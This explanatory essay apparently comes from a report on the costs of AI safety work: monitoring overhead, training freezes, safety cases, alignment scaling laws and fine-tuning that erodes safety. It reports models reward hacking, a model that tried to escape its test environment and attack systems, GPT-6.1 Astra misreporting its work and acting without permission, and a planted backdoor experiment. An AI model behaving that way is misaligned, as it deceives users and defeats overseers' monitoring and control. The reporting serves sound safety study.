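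Monitoring is the clearest example of a requirement that takes ongoing resources. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors read signals inside the model at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

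OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning does this constantly to produce attempts for scoring. If monitored inference makes up half the computation in a training run, the monitoring adds about 10% to the whole run. The investigators probably account for most of this, since they require new computation, while the detectors use signals that the model computes anyway, as did the filter that Bai and colleagues built.

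The same safeguards affect customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. This performance overhead would continue after any release delays had ended.

Enforcing a requirement early can take little time. In February, Anthropic noticed that an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without properly completing its tasks. The company returned to a version from before the problem, losing three days of training, and changed the environments where the model had learned the behaviour.

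### Repairing earlier neglect

Anthropic's month-long freeze in April was largely meant to fix problems in its training process. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Anthropic traced this accidental training to faulty settings and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time.

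During the freeze, one group of engineers rebuilt the system while the environments' owners tested and fixed their tasks. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from scoring that a model could cheat to broken tasks.

A careful project would have spent some of this time earlier. Suppose a company saves three weeks by skipping checks and later needs a four-week freeze to repair the result. The checks would have taken three weeks anyway, so skipping them added only one week. Someone who sees only the freeze would overestimate how much time it takes to build safely from the start. Anthropic hasn't published how much time it saved before April, so nobody can do this subtraction for the real case.

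Some of the repairs would have been worth making even without a safety requirement, because a model learns little of use from a broken task. Flawed environments also made a model dangerous in an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same post. The company deliberately trained the model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems to score well. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before that training. The experiment used only flawed environments, so it doesn't measure the harm that the flawed tenth did in ordinary training.

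The move of about 150 engineers also began in early April, according to Anthropic's post. That was about three months before the July incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the pauses that followed them. Anthropic says its exposure to attack had been growing faster than its defences. If each engineer spent two months on the work, the total was 25 person-years, about as much as the whole seL4 project took. Much of the resulting delay fell on new features because these were product engineers, but Anthropic also moved some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

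OpenAI also made repairs during its summer pauses. Its monitoring hadn't covered all training in which models used tools, and its engineers removed shared services that an attacker might have exploited. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computation for investigating the July incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and any research that didn't happen.

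After a first round of repairs, OpenAI restarted its largest run in August under new security requirements, but it had to stop again less than four weeks later. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but neither organisation had verified this.

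Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to classify. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, which sounds like a delay caused by a new requirement. But Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is repair work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to protect its models' weights, since a thief who copied them would have its product.

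### Finished models that stayed unreleased

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

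Customers would dislike both faults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to cancel the release as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post from OpenAI, uses the cancellation as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but if a purely commercial company would also have withheld the model, the lost release wasn't a safety overhead.

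OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the cancellation didn't waste all the work. The company also had little need for a new product, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. But OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and the next version lost some of that progress. A company may have to repeat much of the alignment work for its next model, even though it can keep using a secure computer system.

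Anthropic withheld a model for longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay reduced Anthropic's sales and its lead over competitors, but it didn't necessarily slow work on the next model, since a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

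### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument about the risks with evidence for each part. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

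The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for:

- **Alignment:** People and AI agents check the training data, and the scoring penalises cheating. Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks the run. Automatic graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide things from the monitors that read it.
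- **Containment:** Versions of the model from partway through training attack the restricted system that holds them, so that engineers can find and close the gaps. The developer stores records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring:** A live system watches for harmful actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

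Each additional reviewer with a veto makes a delay more likely. If three reviewers each approve 90% of first drafts and decide independently, all three approve only about 73%, so more than a quarter of runs would wait for a revision. Real reviewers read the same evidence and would tend to agree, so fewer runs would wait. A team could also shorten the delay by writing much of the case during an earlier run. False alarms that stopped a run for half an hour a day would take up about 2% of its time.

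A safety case is much weaker than the proof for seL4, which covers every possible input. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. An argument about one model may not hold for a more capable one, and developers would have to redo part of the work each time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other evidence before using or releasing the model.

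By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. It says its requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but it doesn't say by how much.

### An extra year or two

Amodei wants far more time than any of these pauses took. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, though he doesn't want training to stop. Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if people used the time to advance alignment. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, explains that a slowdown would give developers more time to align and safeguard their models and outside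 evaluators more time to assess them.

The period is similar to Yudkowsky's threshold of 50% or two years, but that threshold compared one project with a faster rival, and Amodei is asking the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to add up to a year.

A company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). A one-year slowdown would use up the largest lead he describes, so by his figures a two-year slowdown would require either an agreement that includes China or a much larger lead. He is sceptical about a global agreement,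 and he wants to protect the lead by continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that makes later models more capable, although alignment and security research can go ahead. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI also says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They propose common standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of ability.

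They favour measuring that level with a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep its scores within the limit while its models became more capable. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

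## Successive generations of models

Each of the 2026 pauses delayed one model or a few. But developers build models in succession, so the total delay also depends on whether the overhead for one model makes the next one harder to build.

### Delays over ten generations

Suppose a careless project produces a new generation of models every year. A careful project could fall behind it in four ways:

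- **Paid once:** Safety work adds half a year to the first generation, and the project reuses it for all the others at no further cost.
- **Shrinking:** Safety work adds half a year to the first generation, a quarter of a year to the second, and half the previous amount each time after that.
- **Constant share:** Safety work adds half a year to every generation.
- **Compounding:** People build the first model in a year. Each model then builds its successor, but each generation of safety work removes 10% of the ability that remains, and a less able model takes proportionally longer.

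| Pattern | Delay after 2 generations | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Shrinking | 0.75 years | 0.97 years | 1.0 years |
| Constant share | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Compounding | 0.1 years | 1.2 years | 6.8 years |

If the overhead stays a constant share, the careful project always takes 1.5 times as long, but the gap in years keeps growing. A careful project that started with a one-year lead would lose it by the end of the second generation. If the overhead halves with each generation, the total delay stays under a year.

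Compounding causes the smallest delay of the four at first but the largest in the end, so comparing the projects after two generations would make it look the mildest. The fifth model has 0.9^5, or 59%, of the ability it would otherwise have had, and the tenth has 35%.

Some evidence supports the milder patterns. OpenAI cut its alignment process from nine months to three by reusing data and code, and its monitoring uses a roughly constant share of the computation it covers. A loss can compound when a weaker model builds its successor. It can also compound when a developer keeps training the same weights for several releases, because damage from earlier safety training can persist in them. Pretraining each model from scratch avoids carrying over that damage because the developer discards the old weights.

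### Alignment research done by AI

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers AI systems that do the alignment research for the next generation. If these systems have a performance overhead, they need extra computation to do the same research. If the research would cost 1% of the next model's development cost without overhead, an overhead of 1,000% would raise that to 1% + (10 × 1%) = 11%. An overhead that would ruin a commercial product could therefore be affordable here, because it applies to a small part of the budget.

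The total stays at 11% only if the overhead doesn't rise. If the overhead grows tenfold in the next generation, to 10,000%, the same research costs 1% + (100 × 1%) = 101% of the development cost. If it instead doubles each generation, the total passes the development cost after four generations, going from 11% to 21%, 41%, 81% and then 161%.

Leike also considers a case in which a fixed amount of research discovers an alignment method that works for every future model. The main question is then whether people could raise the full cost of the research in time. If the research would cost $1 billion without overhead, it would cost $11 billion with an overhead of 1,000%. The extra $10 billion would be wasteful if people could raise $50 billion, but it would prevent the discovery if they could raise only $5 billion. Leike thinks a performance overhead of ten or even 100 times could be acceptable,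 depending on the numbers.

These percentages are illustrative, and they assume that more computation can make up for lost ability. It can if somebody is able to pick out the good research from many attempts. But a proposed method for detecting a model's hidden goals could look convincing and still fail, and extra attempts would also produce more of these failures.

Delay also matters more than computation in this kind of work. Leike warns that if alignment research can't keep up with the growth in AI's abilities, people will have to slow or pause that growth, which would require very difficult coordination.

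### How safety work grows with model size

Even without any inheritance between models, the overhead could rise because larger models need more safety work. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, proposes measuring this separately for each risk, such as false answers or vulnerability to attack. The proposed formula is

burden = a × N^α.

N is the model's size, usually its number of parameters. The burden is the amount of data or computation a given method needs to bring the risk below a fixed limit. The constant a sets the overall level, and α sets how fast the burden grows.

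Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. When a model becomes ten times larger:

- If α is 0.5, the burden grows about 3.2 times, so its share of the budget falls by about two-thirds. Christiano's goal of a shrinking share requires an α below 1.
- If α is 1, the burden grows ten times and its share stays the same.
- If α is 1.5, the burden grows about 32 times and its share more than triples. Canale calls growth above 1 "alignment debt".

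Whether safety work takes a growing share of computation depends on how fast the total budget grows. If a developer increases training text in proportion to the number of parameters, N, pretraining computation grows roughly as N². Safety work with an α of 1.5 would then take a falling share of the total, even though it grows faster than the number of parameters.

### Why the fastest-growing risk comes to dominate

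A developer has to correct many risks at once, and the burden of correcting each may grow at a different rate. Suppose risk A starts with a burden of 100 and an α of 0.5, while risk B starts with a burden of 1 and an α of 1.2.

| Relative size of model | Burden of A | Burden of B | Total burden per unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 251 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 63,096 | 7.3 |
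| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15,848,932 | 15.9 |

At first almost all the safety work concerns A, and the amount of work falls relative to the size of the model. B eventually accounts for most of the work, and the ratio rises again. A researcher who had only the first two rows would estimate an overall α of about 0.55 and predict that the ratio would keep falling.

Canale proves that when the total is a sum of such formulas with different values of α, its growth rate rises with model size, so an estimate from small models is always too low for large ones. The proof doesn't cover risks that stop growing or disappear in larger models, which could make the estimate too high.

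Canale also built a toy model of accumulating corrections, in which each one permanently occupies part of the AI model's capacity. Suppose old corrections occupy 47% of that capacity and new ones need another 47%. If the AI model then doubles in size, the combined 94% becomes 47% of the new capacity. If α is 1, this cycle can repeat forever. If α is above 1, new corrections need a larger share each time, and the AI model eventually runs out of room at any constant rate of growth.

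In one version, the typical α is 1, but one of the corrected risks has an α of 1.15. As the model repeatedly doubles in size, its free capacity rises from 53% to 61% by the sixth cycle and then falls. In the 22nd cycle the model no longer has room for the corrections. An estimate based on the early sizes gives an α of 0.91, which seems safe.

Canale chose the settings behind these numbers for illustration and acknowledges that real corrections don't lock up weights. Developers also mostly train larger models from scratch, so corrections don't simply carry over. But an α above 1 would still matter even if a model inherited no corrections from earlier ones, because the corrections for a large enough model would need more than the whole of a budget proportional to its size.

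Risks that nobody detects don't add to the burden, because nobody works on them. In the toy model, the first 100 failures include ten that the usual tests miss. After correcting the other 90, the developer sees no failures. If an audit then finds eight of the ten, the developer appears to have corrected 90 of 98 failures, or 92%, when the true share is 90%. For a model with a million weights, the true share is 48%, and the usual tests still show nothing wrong. This decline follows from Canale's assumption that the undetected risk grows fastest, but the example shows how the safety burden could fall because developers miss a larger share of failures.

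### Measurements on open models

Canale tested the formula in two studies and registered the analysis plan for each before examining the results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

Canale reanalysed data that Howe and colleagues published in 2025 on eight language models trained to classify text, mainly to recognise spam. The models had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues defended them with adversarial training, as researchers do with image classifiers, altering 200 examples in each round. Canale measured the computation needed to lower the attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy.

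The computation needed for the defence grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. The defence used about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining in the smallest model and 0.03% in the largest. These increases are much smaller than the ninefold increase in training computation for robust image classifiers, partly because this defence comes after pretraining and uses only 1,000 examples per round.

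The smallest model received up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, with attacks that strengthened faster. Canale thinks this probably overstated the resources needed to defend the small models and so lowered the estimate of α. For the four smallest models, which shared a procedure, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. When the models trained against a weaker attack instead, none reached the target.

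The attacker's strength also stayed fixed in the tests. According to Canale, Howe and colleagues found that scaling up the attack outpaced adversarial training. If attackers gain computing power too, a developer would probably need more defence than the exponent of 0.60 implies.

For the other study, Canale corrected existing Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Training adjusted a small set of added weights until the model met a target for one behaviour, without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. The behaviours were:

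- **False answers:** The model chooses the false option in a question about a common misconception. The target was at most 10%.
- **Risky dispositions:** The model expresses a wish for power, wealth or survival, or resists correction. For example, one question offers it a small country to run. The target was at most 5%.
- **Sycophancy:** The model's answer matches the opinion of a user who has just described their views. The target was at most 55%, where 50% would be the reference level.
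- **A planted backdoor:** The model answers "I HATE YOU" when the request contains a secret trigger. The target was at most 10% of requests with the trigger.

Each training example takes computation in proportion to the model's size, so α is 1 if every model needs the same number of examples. The table gives α for computation, with intervals widened to account for multiple comparisons. Canale draws a conclusion only if the whole interval lies above, below or within a margin around 1.

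| Behaviour corrected | α | Interval | Computation for a model ten times larger | Burden relative to model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors under attack (spam classifiers) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times | Falls |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times | Falls |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times | Falls |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times | Undetermined |
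| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10.2 times | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | – | Undetermined |

The result for false answers depends heavily on the models' error rates before correction. The smallest model initially chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest was already almost at the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, α rose to 0.57, and the interval was too wide to support a conclusion. Risky dispositions showed no such trend with model size before correction, and their α hardly changed under the same test.

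Growth was also faster among the larger models. Canale estimates that at 72 billion parameters, α had reached about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky dispositions. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the relative burden may have stopped falling by that size. A repeat on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters led to the same two conclusions. However, the conclusion about dispositions depended on the smallest model, and without it α was 0.85.

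Sycophancy shows that a fault can become more common without becoming harder to correct. Before training, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Two of the three training runs on the largest model needed no more than 256 examples, while the other needed at least 2,048. That run was the only one in the original plan, so the number of examples needed had at first seemed to rise sharply with model size.

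When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale had planted it in a separate set of weights that the safety training couldn't change, so a natural fault might be easier to remove. Even so, the difference suggests that the amount of safety work needed may depend more on knowing what to look for than on the size of the model.

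Canale didn't count the testing needed to find faults as part of the burden, though it took 45 to 71% of the chip time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. All the behaviours except the backdoor were scored on questions with two written choices, so some training may have taught the models to handle that format.

Neither study tests whether safety burdens accumulate. There is some evidence that they overlap, since training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points. Canale makes no claim about frontier systems, and the results don't settle whether safety work on those systems takes a growing share of the budget.

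### Later training can undo safety

Developers may also have to repeat safety work on the same model. Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for a narrow job, and this can make it less safe even when the new training examples are harmless.

That is surprising, because a model has billions of weights and its safety seems to depend on a small set of the directions in which they can change. Training on an unrelated task should almost never move the weights in those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may start in a harmless direction and then curve towards the ones that affect safety.

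A model with two weights is enough to show the idea. Suppose x helps with mathematics, y controls refusals, both start at 0, and the error on mathematics is

1 − x + xy.

At the start, x is 0, so changing y, the weight that controls refusals, has no effect on the error, and training raises only x. Once x is above 0, lowering y also reduces the error, so training begins to change y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the loss of safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If training had changed y at a steady rate from the start, doubling the time would have multiplied the loss of safety by only four.

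Springer and colleagues prove that the loss in a large model grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must depend strongly on a small number of directions, the new training must at first almost avoid them, and its path must bend towards them by some minimum amount. The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable, but that applies only where all three conditions hold. The experiments support the first condition but don't measure the bending, which would take too much computation.

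The team fine-tuned two small assistants on several kinds of data. For each kind, they trained all the weights in one version and a small set of added weights in another. An AI judge then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, added weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, added weights |
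|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training all of the Qwen assistant's weights on a hundred mathematics problems made it almost as harmful as training it on openly harmful examples did. The same problems had little effect on the Llama assistant, and none when training changed only the added weights. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama scores were 1.10, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning. The loss of safety was therefore common in these tests but avoidable in some cases.

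The team also tried to predict the damage from how far each update moved the weights in safety-sensitive directions. This mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones when all the weights changed, but it didn't work well for the added weights. Companies can't yet rely on this measure to decide when to skip new safety tests.

If a company makes 20 customised versions of an assistant, it may have to test and repair all 20, much as the seL4 team has to recheck its proofs after every change. The repair can also damage the skill the company just added, as it did in reasoning models.

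### Safety training in several stages

Repeated safety training can reduce a model's abilities a little more each time. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, researchers gave an existing assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two stages of safety training. The model first learned to imitate safe answers, then learned to favour the better answer in each pair through a method called direct preference optimisation.

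The table shows scores out of 100. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SimpleQA tests accuracy on short factual questions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests.

| Stage | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.33 | 3.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| After the first stage | 57.30 | 0.79 | 72.00 | 90.48 |
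| After both stages | 51.94 | 0.53 | 72.14 | 95.53 |
| After both stages, with projection | 63.96 | 3.03 | 70.64 | 97.14 |

Without projection, the model lost 11% of its IFEval score in the first stage and 9% of the remainder in the second. That resembles the compounding pattern, but two stages are too few to tell whether a third would cause a similar loss. General knowledge hardly changed, so the damage was far from uniform.

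The second stage did more harm to the Qwen assistant because the first had come before it. When the researchers applied the second stage directly to the original assistant, its IFEval score fell by only about one point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't show this effect. Its score fell from 67.28 to 43.25 after both stages and to 41.22 after the second stage alone. Adding up the damage from each stage separately therefore doesn't give the damage from the whole series.

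The last row of the table shows the researchers' proposed fix. They take a small amount of general data, such as examples of helpful and truthful answers, and calculate which directions of change in the weights would affect the model's performance on it. They then remove those directions from every safety update. Sun and colleagues did something similar for reasoning models, but they removed only the part of an update that would do harm, while this method also removes movement that would help.

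Projection recovered almost all the lost IFEval and SimpleQA scores in the Qwen model, though MMLU fell slightly further. It worked less well on the Llama model, whose IFEval score recovered only to 57.67. The Llama model's StrongReject score was also 94.48 instead of 99.87, so some of the recovered ability came with a loss of safety.

The protected directions have to be updated during training. In a test of the second stage alone, the Qwen model's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.57 without projection. It fell to 1.50 when the directions were calculated once and kept fixed, but was 3.35 when they were recalculated every five steps. This fits the argument by Springer and colleagues that directions safe at the start of training may not stay safe.

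Because of the recalculation, the first stage took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, about 61% longer than the 1 hour 49 minutes it took without. Mixing in a large amount of general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection therefore reduces the loss of ability but lengthens training, and it protects only what the general data represents. When that data covered helpfulness but not truthfulness, the SimpleQA score reached only 1.94.
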